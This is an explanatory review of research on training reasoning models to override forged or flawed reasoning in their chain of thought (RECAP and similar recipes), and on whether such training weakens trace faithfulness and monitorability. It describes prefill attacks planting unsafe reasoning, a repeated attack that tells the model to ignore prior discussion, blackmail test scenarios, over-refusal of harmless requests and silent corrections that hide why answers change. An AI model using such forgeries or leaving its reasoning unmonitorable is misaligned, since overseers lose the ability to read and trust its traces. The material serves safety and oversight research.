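# Side effects of training models to doubt their own chain of thought

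## Reasoning traces, forged reasoning and what oversight needs from a trace

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out its reasoning before it answers. This text, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, can run to tens of thousands of words, and markers usually separate it from the answer. Developers and outside researchers read traces, or have other AI models read them, to check whether a model is cheating on a task, has misunderstood it or is about to take a harmful action.

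Anyone who can insert text into a model's reasoning trace, or make other text pass for the model's reasoning, can also try to steer its answer. Such text, which the model did not write, is forged reasoning. Some developers now use override training, which gives models forged or flawed reasoning and rewards them for reaching the right answer anyway. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents one form of it, called RECAP. The aim is to make models harder to mislead, but it is much less clear how the training affects the reasoning that a model writes for itself on ordinary questions, where nothing is forged.

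### How a trace leads to an answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it takes in the user's question and everything written so far, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. The trace comes before the answer, so it is part of the model's input when the answer begins.

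Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe the trace as working memory. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, passes information through a fixed number of layers for each token. If a calculation needs more sequential steps than those layers allow, the model has to write intermediate results into the text and read them back. It therefore needs the trace to solve hard enough problems, but may be able to solve easy ones without it.

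Nothing in this procedure labels each sentence with its author. A prefill is text that someone places at the start of the model's output or reasoning for the model to continue, and it arrives in the same stream as the model's own tokens. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) reports that models judge the source of text largely by how it sounds. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) altered the traces of four open models and found that detection stayed at chance unless the prompt warned of possible changes. With the warning, detection was only modestly better, even when half the trace was missing. Models do have some internal signal of authorship, since *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that they continue their own text with more confidence than text by other models.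 But that signal seldom leads a model to object, and by default it builds on whatever reasoning is already there.

In an invented example, a model is asked when a train arrives if it leaves at 14:40 and the journey takes 95 minutes. The model would normally write in its trace that 95 minutes is 1 hour 35 minutes, so the train arrives at 16:15. Someone instead plants the sentence "95 minutes is 1 hour 25 minutes" in the trace and lets the model continue. The model may add 1 hour 25 minutes and answer 16:05. It may make a stated correction, writing "wait, 95 minutes is 1 hour 35 minutes" and answering 16:15. Or it may make a silent correction, answering 16:15 without mentioning the planted sentence.

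How often each happens depends heavily on the task. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took correct solutions by Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small open model, altered one step, cut off the rest and had the model continue from there. Over 21,238 continuations, the planted error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic problems, 22.3% on a multiple-choice knowledge test and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The arithmetic problems were altered in a different way from the other tests, but altering numbers in a harder set of arithmetic problems produced a rate of 64.5%. The split between stated and silent corrections is much less reliable, because an AI judge sorted the recoveries and the share it classed as silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% depending on how its instructions were worded.

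A planted sentence also has to fit the model's own reasoning to have much effect. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) inserted sentences into traces from scenarios in which models can resort to blackmail. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other traces barely changed the final decision, and the models often ignored or soon overrode them. Sentences that the model itself generated at that point in the trace had a much larger effect, in some cases removing the blackmail altogether. A model's response to a crude forgery is therefore weak evidence of how much it relies on its own reasoning.

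### What reinforcement learning rewards

Most reasoning models acquire their habits through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many outputs and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, gives a well-documented version. For each question the model writes a group of 16 outputs, each with its own trace and answer. A program gives each output a reward *r*, and the training step uses the output's advantage, its standing relative to the group:

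*A* = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

If a right answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are right, then each right output has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the right outputs, including those in the trace, and lowers the probability of the tokens in the wrong ones, within limits that keep each update small.

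DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first model in that work, was rewarded only for correct answers and for using the required format. During training, its traces grew longer, and at one stage it suddenly began to use the word "wait" more often as it went back over its steps. The reward did not directly favor such doubt expressions. They presumably spread because outputs with this kind of checking ended in right answers more often.

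The same logic applies to override training. The forged text comes from outside the model, so training adjusts only what the model writes after it. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the model gets the same reward whether it states its correction or makes it silently. Any other habit that leads it to the right answer despite the forgery is rewarded equally, including giving the trace less weight in general.

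### Faithfulness, causal dependence, monitorability and legibility

A trace is faithful to the degree that it reflects what led the model to its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) breaks faithfulness into four requirements. The steps must matter to the conclusion; the conclusion must rest on the stated reasoning, not on an undisclosed cause; the trace must include every critical factor; and the steps should meet normal standards of reasoning. The last requirement is looser in their account, because a trace can be an accurate record of bad reasoning.

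Researchers cannot yet read a model's internal computation as a line of argument, so they test faithfulness indirectly. One way is to measure causal dependence, which is how much changing the trace changes the answer. If edits rarely change the answer, Korbak and colleagues note, the trace may be mostly for show and contribute little to the answer. But even if edits often change the answer, the trace may not be faithful. Jia and Mu stress that their experiment tests whether the text constrains the answer, not whether it describes the computation that produced the answer.

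Monitorability is how well an observer who reads the trace can detect a specified behaviour or influence, so it depends on the observer as well as the model. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, give the example of a faithful output in French and a monitor that can't read French. Their score multiplies the share of positive cases that the monitor flags by the share of negative cases that it doesn't flag, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. They also argue that oversight doesn't require faithfulness as long as the monitor identifies the property it is looking for.

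Legibility is how easily a reader can follow the trace. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) rates it from 0 to 4, and also rates coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the steps a reader would need to reach the same output. A trace can score 4 for legibility even if it is confused or wrong.

The silent correction in the train example leaves a trace with some of these properties but not others. The trace is legible, but the answer does not depend on the planted sentence, and the trace is unfaithful because it omits whatever supplied the missing ten minutes. A monitor that checks the arithmetic will notice the mismatch, but the trace gives it no evidence of why the model departed from the planted sentence. Models also make silent corrections when no error has been planted. Barez and colleagues describe a trace that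 gives a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 and later uses the correct value, 13, without comment.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that evidence for one of these properties should never stand in for evidence for another. In the first of their two examples, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model looked for security flaws in code. Suppressing a direction in the model's internal activity that the researchers had linked to identifying a flaw changed 15 of 59 verdicts, while suppressing random directions changed 5 to 11. This is some evidence that the stated reasoning corresponds to something that affects the answer. Yet a jury of three AI models, which had the code, the trace, the answer and a reference answer, gave exactly the right grade to only 42% of the analyses, compared with the 53% it would have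 scored by labelling every analysis "correct".

In the second case, by contrast, the questions included a false claim that an expert endorsed a wrong option. A monitor correctly identified whether the claim had changed the answer in all 22 test cases. A rule that used only the final answer did just as well, so the trace added nothing to the monitor's accuracy. Seven attempts to locate the mechanism inside the model failed, and it remained unknown whether the traces were faithful.

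Neither case is strong on its own. The effect on verdicts in the first is borderline (p = 0.051), and 22 selected cases is a small sample. But they are enough to show that a good result on one property does not justify a claim about the other. The same applies to override training. Even if monitors caught misbehaviour as well after the training as before, answers might no longer depend on the traces. Li and colleagues want researchers to list each link in the chain from model to trace to answer to monitor, and to mark it as supported, unsupported or assumed. In their worked example, the link from trace to answer, which is the one override training acts on, is assumed.

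### Doubting a step and doubting its source

A model can reject a planted sentence because it doubts the content ("this is wrong") or the source ("I did not write this"). Doubting the content works equally on forgeries and on the model's own mistakes, but only if the model can see the mistake. Doubting the source could in principle defeat a forgery with no visible mistake, but the model would have to recognise its own writing. Napa and colleagues found little sign of that ability. Their models were about as good at spotting changes in other models' traces as in their own, which suggests that they were noticing oddities in the text rather than recognising their own writing.

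Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, measured something close to both. They asked models for simple preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters, and planted text arguing for the option the model normally rejects. They recorded detection if the model disowned the text when asked, and resistance if its final choice moved away from the planted one. Across models, the two were almost uncorrelated (0.08). When the forged reasoning was in a marked block of its reply, Claude Opus 4.5 resisted without detecting the forgery in 25% of trials, and detected it but still went along with it in 11%. A writing style unlike the model's own mainly raised detection, while a clash with the model's usual preference mainly raised resistance. Resistance only approximates doubt about content, because these preferences have no correct answer.

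Doubt about a trace's content and doubt about its source probably have different side effects. A model that doubts content more should check its genuine steps more, which makes the trace longer and may catch real errors. Misplaced doubt about source would lead a model to disown its own reasoning. Wang and colleagues saw a mild version of this when they warned models about possible prefills. The models detected more prefills but also flagged more unaltered text by mistake. The warning was a prompt, however, and training may have different effects.

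### What oversight and security each ask for

Oversight requires the answer to follow from the trace, because otherwise reading the trace reveals little about the answer, but security requires the answer to withstand a corrupted trace. If a researcher changes a step and the answer stays the same, the result can therefore count against the model, because the trace may not affect the answer, or in its favor, because the model may be hard to fool.

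The conflict matters in practice because models increasingly receive steps they did not write. Jia and Mu list tool outputs, retrieved documents, traces from other AI agents, edited reasoning and hostile content as examples. In their results, the model ignored the altered step on easy tasks, which leaves a monitor little to learn from the trace. On hard tasks, it often carried the error into its answer.

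A model could meet both demands by relying on its genuine reasoning, rejecting a forged step and writing down what was wrong with it. The answer would then still follow from the whole trace, including the correction. But training might produce a simpler solution, in which no sentence of the trace, forged or genuine, affects the answer much. The model can ignore less of the trace on hard problems, because it needs the trace as working memory.

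A direct test would give a model the same questions before and after override training, with no forged reasoning. Researchers would then compare how far the answers depend on the traces, how well one fixed monitor can detect specified behaviours, and how long and legible the traces are. A control version, trained for as long on the same questions but without forgeries, would show which changes come from reinforcement learning in general. Dependence would be hard to measure by editing traces, because an edited trace is a kind of forgery, which override training teaches the model to disregard.

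Such comparisons exist for other kinds of training. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained an open OpenAI model to write shorter traces and had an AI judge rate their coverage and legibility together on a scale of 0 to 4. On graduate-level science questions, the average rating fell from 3.794 to 3.480 over 200 training steps. Guan and colleagues tracked monitorability during two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs. It rose early and then stayed largely level, apart from a marked dip midway through one run. No one appears to have published such a comparison for override training, so the evidence on its side effects is mostly indirect.

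## How models are trained to override forged reasoning

RECAP, the best-documented form of override training, started from a measurement of how readily reasoning models follow text planted in their traces. Peng and colleagues tested five models that DeepSeek had made by training smaller open models on R1's output. They took the first 200 words of the least safe model's reasoning about harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a set of 313, and had the other four models continue from those words. GPT-4o judged whether each final response was safe. Safety scores fell by an average of 36.4%. When the planted words came from the safest model instead, the other four models' scores rose by an average of 91.7%.

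Those figures average relative changes, which makes good reasoning seem to have a far larger effect than bad reasoning. Most of the 91.7% comes from the smallest model, whose score rose from 14.01 to 51.12. In percentage points the two effects are almost the same size, with an average fall of about 21 and an average rise of about 20. A sixth model, Qwen3-4B, scored 95.21 on its own and 76.68 with the unsafe reasoning. Its score also fell, to 84.35, with reasoning from DeepSeek's safest model, which was less safe than Qwen3-4B. The models tended to take on the quality of the reasoning they received, and Peng and colleagues saw the same pattern in mathematics and over-refusal.

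Some larger commercial models had shown a similar weakness. *Process or Result?* (Cui, Hooi and colleagues, 2025) altered a digit in the results of correct traces and gave the traces back to models as their "previous thought". On six word problems, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao adopted the altered digit in every scored case, although they could solve the problems unaided. OpenAI's o3-mini never did. The test was tiny, and the altered text was in the prompt, not in the models' reasoning.

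Peng and colleagues attribute models' difficulty overriding forged reasoning to the way reinforcement learning usually works. During training, a model starts from its own reasoning, so it gets little practice at recovering from a start much worse than any it would write. RECAP trains models to recover from such starts.

### How RECAP forges the reasoning

The name stands for Robust Safety Alignment via Counter-Aligned Prefilling. "Counter-aligned" means the planted reasoning leads away from the response the developers want, so its content depends on the prompt.

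The prefill reasons towards helping with harmful prompts and towards refusing harmless ones. For the first kind, Peng and colleagues sampled five traces per prompt from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with weak safety training. They kept one that a safety classifier labelled unsafe or, if there was none, the one it rated least likely to be safe. For the second kind, they trained the same model only on examples about harmful requests, which made it refuse almost indiscriminately, and then collected its reasoning about harmless prompts. The second kind stops a model from earning high rewards simply by refusing whenever its reasoning looks suspicious.

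The training set had 5,000 prompts: 1,000 harmful, 1,000 harmless but likely to trigger refusals, and 3,000 in mathematics. Half of the harmful and harmless prompts came with a 500-word prefill, and the mathematics prompts had none. The model therefore wrote its whole trace itself on roughly four in five prompts.

### What the training step rewards

The model writes 16 continuations, or rollouts, for each prompt. A separate model or program scores each one using only the prompt and the final response, not the trace. IBM's Granite Guardian scores safety, a Llama model scores whether a harmless request got a helpful response, and a program checks the mathematics. The scores become advantages in the same way as for DeepSeek-R1.

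RECAP then adjusts the model with DAPO, a variant of DeepSeek's reinforcement learning algorithm. In simplified form, training tries to raise this quantity:

*J*(θ) = average over prompts of (1/*N*) Σᵢ Σₜ min[ *ρ*ᵢₜ *A*ᵢ , clip(*ρ*ᵢₜ, 0.8, 1.28) *A*ᵢ ]

- θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training changes.
- *i* counts the rollouts in the group.
- *t* counts the tokens in a rollout, starting from the first token after the prefill, or from the first token of the trace if there is no prefill.
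- *N* is the total number of tokens that the model itself wrote across the group.
- *A*ᵢ is the advantage of rollout *i*, and every token in the rollout shares it.
- *ρ*ᵢₜ is the probability of the token under the current weights, divided by its probability under the weights that produced the rollout. It starts at 1.
- clip(*ρ*ᵢₜ, 0.8, 1.28) holds that ratio between 0.8 and 1.28.

For a rollout with a positive advantage, raising a token's probability increases *J* only until the probability has grown by 28%. For a rollout with a negative advantage, lowering the probability increases *J* only until the probability has fallen by 20%.

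RECAP changes only where *t* starts in the formula. This excludes the forged words, so training never makes the model more likely to write them. DAPO also discards any group in which all rollouts score zero or all score above a set threshold, so the model learns nothing from a forgery that misleads it in all 16 rollouts.

Consider an invented group of four rollouts. A user asks how to get into a neighbour's flat without a key, and the forged reasoning has begun to list tools. The first rollout states a correction: "wait, this plan would help someone commit a burglary, so I should drop it." It then refuses. The second moves from the tools to the landlord's phone number without comment, and also refuses. The other two finish the list and hand it over. With rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the calculation is:

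- stated correction: (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1
- silent correction: (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1
- each harmful response: (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1

Training gives the same weight to every token it reinforces, whether the token is part of a sentence that names the flaw in the forged reasoning or part of an unexplained change of subject. A longer rollout has more total influence because it has more tokens, even if the extra tokens are padding.

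RECAP's actual safety rewards are graded, so two refusals could receive slightly different scores. The scorer does not see the reasoning, so any difference would come from the wording of the responses. Corrections stated in the reasoning could still become more common indirectly. Once a model has written that a plan is criminal, those words become part of its input and may make a refusal more likely. If so, stated corrections would succeed more often, and training would reinforce them more often. Whether this happens depends on the model and the task, and the training objective does not guarantee it.

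Peng and colleagues print examples that come close to both kinds. In one, the forged reasoning is about building a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The trained model interrupts it with "But wait, why would someone want to do this?" and calls the plan illegal. In the other, a user asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. The forged reasoning is that the question is unsafe and that the model must not give any instructions. The trained model then offers "alternative solutions", which are ordinary ways of stopping the program, and gives the instructions in its response. The reasoning trace contains no retraction of the claim that the question is unsafe.

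### What RECAP achieved

Peng and colleagues trained two of the DeepSeek models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. As a control, they trained each model with DAPO on the same prompts but without forgeries. The scores below are percentages averaged over three runs, and higher is better.

| Test | 8B before training | 8B, ordinary RL | 8B, RECAP | 14B before training | 14B, ordinary RL | 14B, RECAP |
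|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT (harmful requests) | 57.83 | 96.81 | 99.68 | 68.69 | 99.04 | 99.04 |
| StrongREJECT with unsafe prefill | 45.05 | 79.23 | 98.70 | 49.20 | 80.51 | 98.08 |
| WildJailbreak (disguised harmful requests) | 24.40 | 72.90 | 88.75 | 34.40 | 77.60 | 91.65 |
| Fortress (expert-written attacks) | 60.83 | 68.86 | 86.84 | 57.91 | 67.85 | 80.17 |
| XSTest (harmless requests answered) | 90.40 | 78.00 | 91.87 | 96.00 | 96.80 | 96.80 |
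| Fortress, harmless requests answered | 90.00 | 82.80 | 91.80 | 95.00 | 95.00 | 97.60 |
| MATH-500 | 81.00 | 82.20 | 83.60 | 86.40 | 88.80 | 90.00 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 90.32 | 93.71 | 93.72 | 95.20 | 97.19 | 97.77 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 70.00 | 66.67 | 70.00 | 86.67 | 86.67 | 86.67 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning was enough to make both models refuse plain harmful requests, but it left a gap of 17 to 19 points when the trace began with unsafe reasoning. RECAP almost closed that gap. It also improved jailbreak scores by 12 to 18 points, although those tests included no planted reasoning. On WildJailbreak, the control was safer early in training, and RECAP overtook it only later.

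Ordinary training made the 8B model refuse many more harmless requests, and RECAP prevented this. The 14B model did not have this problem under either kind of training. The differences in mathematics are small. The two 8B versions are 3.33 points apart on AIME 2024, which is one problem out of 30. These results suggest only that RECAP did not reduce accuracy in mathematics, where training included no forged reasoning.

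The safety gains look solid. Three people rated 250 of the responses and found 82.0% safe under ordinary training and 92.8% under RECAP, close to GPT-4o's ratings of 82.4% and 93.6%. The gains also don't seem to depend on the model recognising the test prefills, which came from a 1.5-billion-parameter relative of the model that wrote the training prefills. A Qwen model scored 99.68 on the prefilled StrongREJECT prompts whether its training prefills came from a small Llama model or from the DeepSeek family. RECAP also raised the 8B model's safety by 17 to 27 points against five attacks absent from its training, including requests disguised as code.

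In a repeated version of the attack, the attacker inserts forged reasoning, lets the model recover, then tells it to ignore the discussion so far and inserts the forged reasoning again. After three rounds, RECAP's safety score was still 97.44, compared with 69.65 for ordinary training. The RECAP-trained models also stayed mostly safe when the attacker replaced the whole reasoning trace.

### How much forgery, and of what kind

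Peng and colleagues varied the recipe on the 8B model, using only the 2,000 harmful and harmless prompts and planting reasoning only for the harmful ones. They report these scores without error ranges, so differences of a point or two mean little.

The first variation was the share of harmful prompts with a forgery.

| Share with forged reasoning | StrongREJECT with prefill | WildJailbreak | Fortress | XSTest | Fortress, harmless |
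|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.54 | 69.15 | 71.32 | 90.40 | 92.00 |
| 25% | 95.21 | 67.15 | 71.92 | 96.00 | 94.40 |
| 50% | 96.46 | 79.25 | 80.40 | 92.00 | 94.13 |
| 75% | 96.81 | 85.79 | 85.18 | 91.16 | 90.40 |
| 100% | 97.44 | 80.40 | 82.66 | 89.80 | 88.80 |

Models trained with planted reasoning for every harmful prompt were less helpful than those trained with it for half. They scored slightly higher on both jailbreak tests than models trained at 50%, but lower than those trained at 75%. Peng and colleagues chose 50% as the best compromise between safety and over-refusal.

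They attribute the decline between 75% and 100% prefilling to the model never learning to start safe reasoning itself, because every harmful prompt comes with reasoning already started. The scores fit this explanation, since performance kept improving on the test that supplies a forged start but fell on the jailbreak tests, where the model has to write its own. This is a side effect on genuine reasoning, although the evidence is indirect and comes from one model. The loss of helpfulness probably has another cause. Every forgery in these runs required the model to turn towards refusal, and there were no harmless prompts with refusing prefills to teach it to turn towards helping.

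The length of the planted text had a similar optimum. Going from 100 to 500 words raised safety on the prefilled prompts from 92.97 to 98.39 and on WildJailbreak from 73.85 to 83.71. At 700 words both scores slipped, and XSTest fell from 91.20 to 86.80. Fortress was an exception, scoring highest at 700 words (86.45). Peng and colleagues suggest that the other scores fell because the model came to rely too much on the planted text.

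Whether the planted reasoning was safe or unsafe mattered most. The 8B model scored 33.85 on WildJailbreak when trained with safe reasoning planted for the harmful prompts, 63.40 with no prefill, and 89.50 with unsafe reasoning. A model given safe reasoning could earn its reward by following it, so it learned little about reaching a safe response on its own. The gains therefore come from having to depart from the planted reasoning, not from mere exposure to someone else's text.

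All the planted text in RECAP's training data is bad, so a model is never rewarded for continuing sound reasoning that it didn't write. The model could learn to examine the content of its trace, but it could also learn to discount openings that look like someone else's writing, or to give less weight to the early part of any trace on a sensitive topic. Half of the sensitive prompts have no prefill, which should discourage the last of these because the model benefits there from writing a good opening itself. However, no experiment in the paper tests which of these the model learns.

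### What Peng and colleagues did not test

The RECAP paper reports no test of faithfulness or monitorability in its main text or appendices. Peng and colleagues did not edit the traces that trained models wrote on ordinary questions to see whether the answers changed. They also did not ask a monitor to detect anything from the traces, or plant sound reasoning in a trained model to see whether it would still use it. The closest measurements are of how often models self-reflected, which increased, and of trace length, which changed little overall. The claim that models "internalize" safety values rests mainly on final responses, and a model can give a safe response that depends little on its trace.

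RECAP and its control would still suit a direct test well, because they use the same starting model, prompts, rewards and algorithm but differ in the forgeries. The code is public, so others could retrain both models and compare their ordinary traces.

### The same reward in mathematics

Several other groups have rewarded models for reaching the right answer from a bad start, often to improve their mathematics rather than their security. Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) used the method closest to RECAP in *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* They had GPT-4o-mini write one flawed step for each problem, placed it at the start of the solution and trained Qwen3-4B with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. On problems that began with a flawed step, the trained model got 24% right, compared with 19% after ordinary reinforcement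 learning and 20% before any training. On clean problems, both trained versions got 41% right.

With 100 test problems, each of those percentages has a standard error of about four points, so the advantage over ordinary training could be due to chance. Amjith and colleagues first tried an AI judge that gave partial credit for intermediate steps, but dropped it because the model scored 31%, against 34% with the answer-only reward. That gives developers who care mainly about accuracy a reason to leave the reasoning trace out of the reward.

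Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *DenoiseRL*, adjusted the difficulty as training went on. A weak model supplied wrong solutions, and the stronger model had to continue from the first part of one. For each problem, a simple rule set the fraction ρ of the wrong solution to show next:

new ρ = old ρ + 0.2 × (*a* − 0.75), kept between 0 and 0.5

Here *a* is the share of the 16 latest rollouts that reached the right answer. If 15 of 16 recovered, *a* is 0.94 and the next attempt includes almost four percentage points more of the wrong solution, while if only 8 recovered, it includes five points less. As in RECAP, the loss excludes the planted tokens. Average accuracy over five tests rose from 39.6% under ordinary reinforcement learning to 42.2% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 43.0% to 44.9% for an 8-billion-parameter model. Training the 4-billion-parameter model with correct prefixes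 from the same weak model gave 36.6%, lower than ordinary training, which matches RECAP's result with safe prefills.

Xu and colleagues also compared sources of bad reasoning. Errors that the model had written before training were the most disruptive at first, but the model soon learned to recover from most of them. These errors cut accuracy by an average of 14.9 points over the run. Errors from the small outside model were less disruptive but more persistent, and random tokens had little effect. The strong early effect of the model's own errors is consistent with the blackmail experiments of Macar and colleagues.

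In this recipe, the planted text may contain no visible mistake and only start in a direction that tends to fail, so the model may have no particular sentence to correct. One published example contains a clear error. The planted solution finds two of the nine possible enrolments for a school and adds them up to 392. The trained model writes "Let's re-evaluate the problem step by step", finds all nine and gives the correct total of 1,575. It expresses doubt but doesn't identify the mistake in the earlier list. A reader can find the mistake by comparing the two calculations, but by a strict standard this is a silent correction. The researchers chose this single example, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

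### Recipes that train the correction itself

Rewarding only the final answer doesn't work when a forgery is so effective that no rollout recovers, because there is nothing to reinforce. Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* by also training the model to imitate repairs. In their method, GASP, one model plays two roles. The "polluter" takes a correct trace and rewrites a passage about a tenth of the trace's length so that it misleads but sounds coherent. The "agent" continues from the altered trace. The agent gets a reward of 1 for a right answer, and the polluter gets 1 when the agent fails, so the forgeries get harder as the agent improves.

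To produce a repair, GASP shows the model the original passage next to the altered one and asks for a fix. It then trains the model to write that fix when it sees only the altered passage. Four models were tested on school mathematics problems that they could reliably solve from a clean start, but with a trace that GPT-5 had corrupted. They solved 12% to 15% of the problems before training, 34% to 44% after training with the answer-only reward, and 96% to 99% after training that also used the repairs.

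RECAP worked without such help, perhaps because its models succeeded more often before training. The 8B model gave a safe response to 45% of the prefilled harmful prompts at that stage, so many groups would have contained successes to reinforce.

GASP also uses a small maze to study how recovery training affects existing skills. A program first learned a route from one starting point and then trained from a second, misleading one. When it was rewarded only for reaching the goal, it wandered and often failed to use the old route even after finding it again. When it imitated its own successful returns, it learned faster and kept the route. The maze program has no reasoning trace, but the experiment shows that learning to recover from a bad start can disturb behaviour learned from a good one. Li and colleagues found that a language model's internal activity drifted less, and its accuracy on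 an unrelated set of questions fell less, when it imitated its own repairs instead of GPT-5's.

*AdvChain* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains models without reinforcement learning. A stronger model rewrites existing traces to insert a flaw followed by an explicit correction. In 800 of the 1,000 training examples, the flaw is a step towards complying with a harmful request, which the trace then refutes. In the other 200, the flaw is unnecessary caution about a harmless request, which the trace then identifies as a false alarm. The model learns to reproduce the entire text, including the flaw. When Zhu and colleagues planted a malicious turn in the traces of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the rate of harmful responses fell from 74.67% before training to 9.33% after. Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose slightly, from 16.80% to 18.00%.

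AdvChain's training text spells out each correction, so the model learns to state its corrections explicitly. A drawback is that the loss also covers the flawed reasoning, which teaches the model to produce a temptation and then reject it. RECAP never teaches a model to write the forged reasoning. A model trained with AdvChain could plausibly start producing and rejecting temptations on ordinary requests, and a monitor would then have to distinguish rehearsed temptations from real ones.

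A third option is to keep the forged prefills and extend the reward to the trace. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) does this with RECAP-style prefills on half of its training data. Its reward penalises a mismatch between the reasoning the model writes after the prefill and its final response. In the example of the neighbour's flat, this should lower the score of a rollout that continues planning the break-in and then refuses. The penalty would not necessarily distinguish the stated correction from the silent one, because the later reasoning agrees with the refusal in both rollouts.

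### Recipes that use the model's own mistakes

Two further methods use the model's own bad reasoning instead of forged reasoning. *Self-ReSET* (2026) finds the point where a model's traces become unsafe, cuts them there and stores the beginnings. The model then practises recovering from these stored failures. Because the model wrote them itself, it can't rely on an unfamiliar style to spot the bad reasoning and has to react to the content.

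In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) did something similar in mathematics and measured a side effect. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that could already solve most of its training problems. They sampled 128 attempts at each problem and selected 2,147 problems with one to seven wrong attempts. For each of these, they cut one wrong attempt short at a point from which the model succeeded about half the time. When the reward is 0 or 1, a success rate near one half gives the most varied rewards within a group of attempts, and so the strongest training signal. Training from these partial attempts raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 40.6% to 44.5%, while ordinary training on the same problems left it at 40.7%.

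They then had each model continue from the first 30% of its own earlier responses to 131 problems.

| Model | No prefix | After a wrong start | After a correct start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.3 | 38.3 | 70.3 |
| Ordinary RL, same problems | 51.9 | 38.8 | 68.4 |
| Trained on failed starts | 53.4 | 46.9 | 65.5 |

Training on failed starts reduced the damage of a wrong start from 12.0 points to 6.5, but it also reduced the benefit of a correct one from 20.0 points to 12.1. After a correct start, the trained model ended up less accurate than the untrained model, so having less room to improve doesn't fully explain the smaller benefit. Ordinary reinforcement learning on harder problems produced similar overall accuracy and kept nearly all of the benefit of a correct start, at 19.1 points.

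Kim and colleagues call the trade-off mild, and overall accuracy did improve. But the result is the most direct warning for oversight among these recipes, because after the training the model's answers followed less reliably from the correct starts, which were its own sound reasoning. The result comes from one small model in one subject, and every training example began with a failed attempt, whereas RECAP leaves most of its prompts unchanged.

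## Whether answers still depend on the reasoning after such training

The models that Kim and colleagues trained on failed starts became less sensitive to bad starts, but also to good ones. A much smaller experiment offers a possible explanation. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) trained tiny transformers on arithmetic in which some of the written steps were wrong. Under certain conditions, the transformers stopped using the steps altogether. The experiment is only indirect evidence because it did not involve override training, but it let the researchers control exactly how often each part of the input was wrong.

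### Arithmetic with corrupted steps

Each training example consists of a problem, one reasoning step and an answer:

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The arithmetic is modulo 97, so numbers wrap around after 96 and −1 becomes 96. The step carries out the multiplication and leaves one addition or subtraction for the answer. The standard model has three layers and learns from 2 million such examples to predict the next symbol.

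Wang and colleagues add two kinds of noise. With probability ε₁, they replace one of the two multiplied numbers in the prompt with a random number. With probability ε₂, they replace the product in the step. The final answer always comes from the original problem. Step noise might turn the example above into 2 × 9 − 19 → 50 − 19 → 96. A model that works from the step would then wrongly answer 31, while one that works from the prompt would answer 96.

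In perfect stepwise reasoning, the answer depends only on the written step, while in perfect skip-step reasoning it depends only on the prompt. To tell them apart, the researchers replace the number in the model's own step with a random one and count how often the model's most likely answer stays the same. The answer nearly always changes if the reasoning is perfectly stepwise and never changes if it is perfectly skip-step.

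### Why noise in the steps favours the prompt

Suppose the prompt noise is 1% and the step noise is 10%. Leaving aside rare coincidences, the prompt and the step disagree in these cases:

- only the step is wrong: 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.099
- only the prompt is wrong: 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009
- both are wrong: 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001

The prompt and the step disagree with a total probability of 0.109, and when they do, there is a 0.099 / 0.109 = 91% chance that only the step is wrong. A model that always works from the prompt is right 99% of the time, while one that always works from the step is right 90% of the time. Training reduces the loss, which is a penalty for giving the right answer a low probability, so it pushes the model towards the prompt. If the noise levels were swapped, training would push the model towards the step instead.

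| Prompt noise | Step noise | Disagreements where only the step is wrong | Disagreements where only the prompt is wrong | Reasoning at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 91% | 8% | Skip-step |
| 10% | 10% | 47% | 47% | Mixed |
| 10% | 1% | 8% | 91% | Stepwise |

The percentages follow from the noise levels, and the last column gives what Wang and colleagues observed. In the mixed mode, the model answers normally if the prompt and step agree. If they disagree, it spreads its probability almost evenly over all 97 possible answers.

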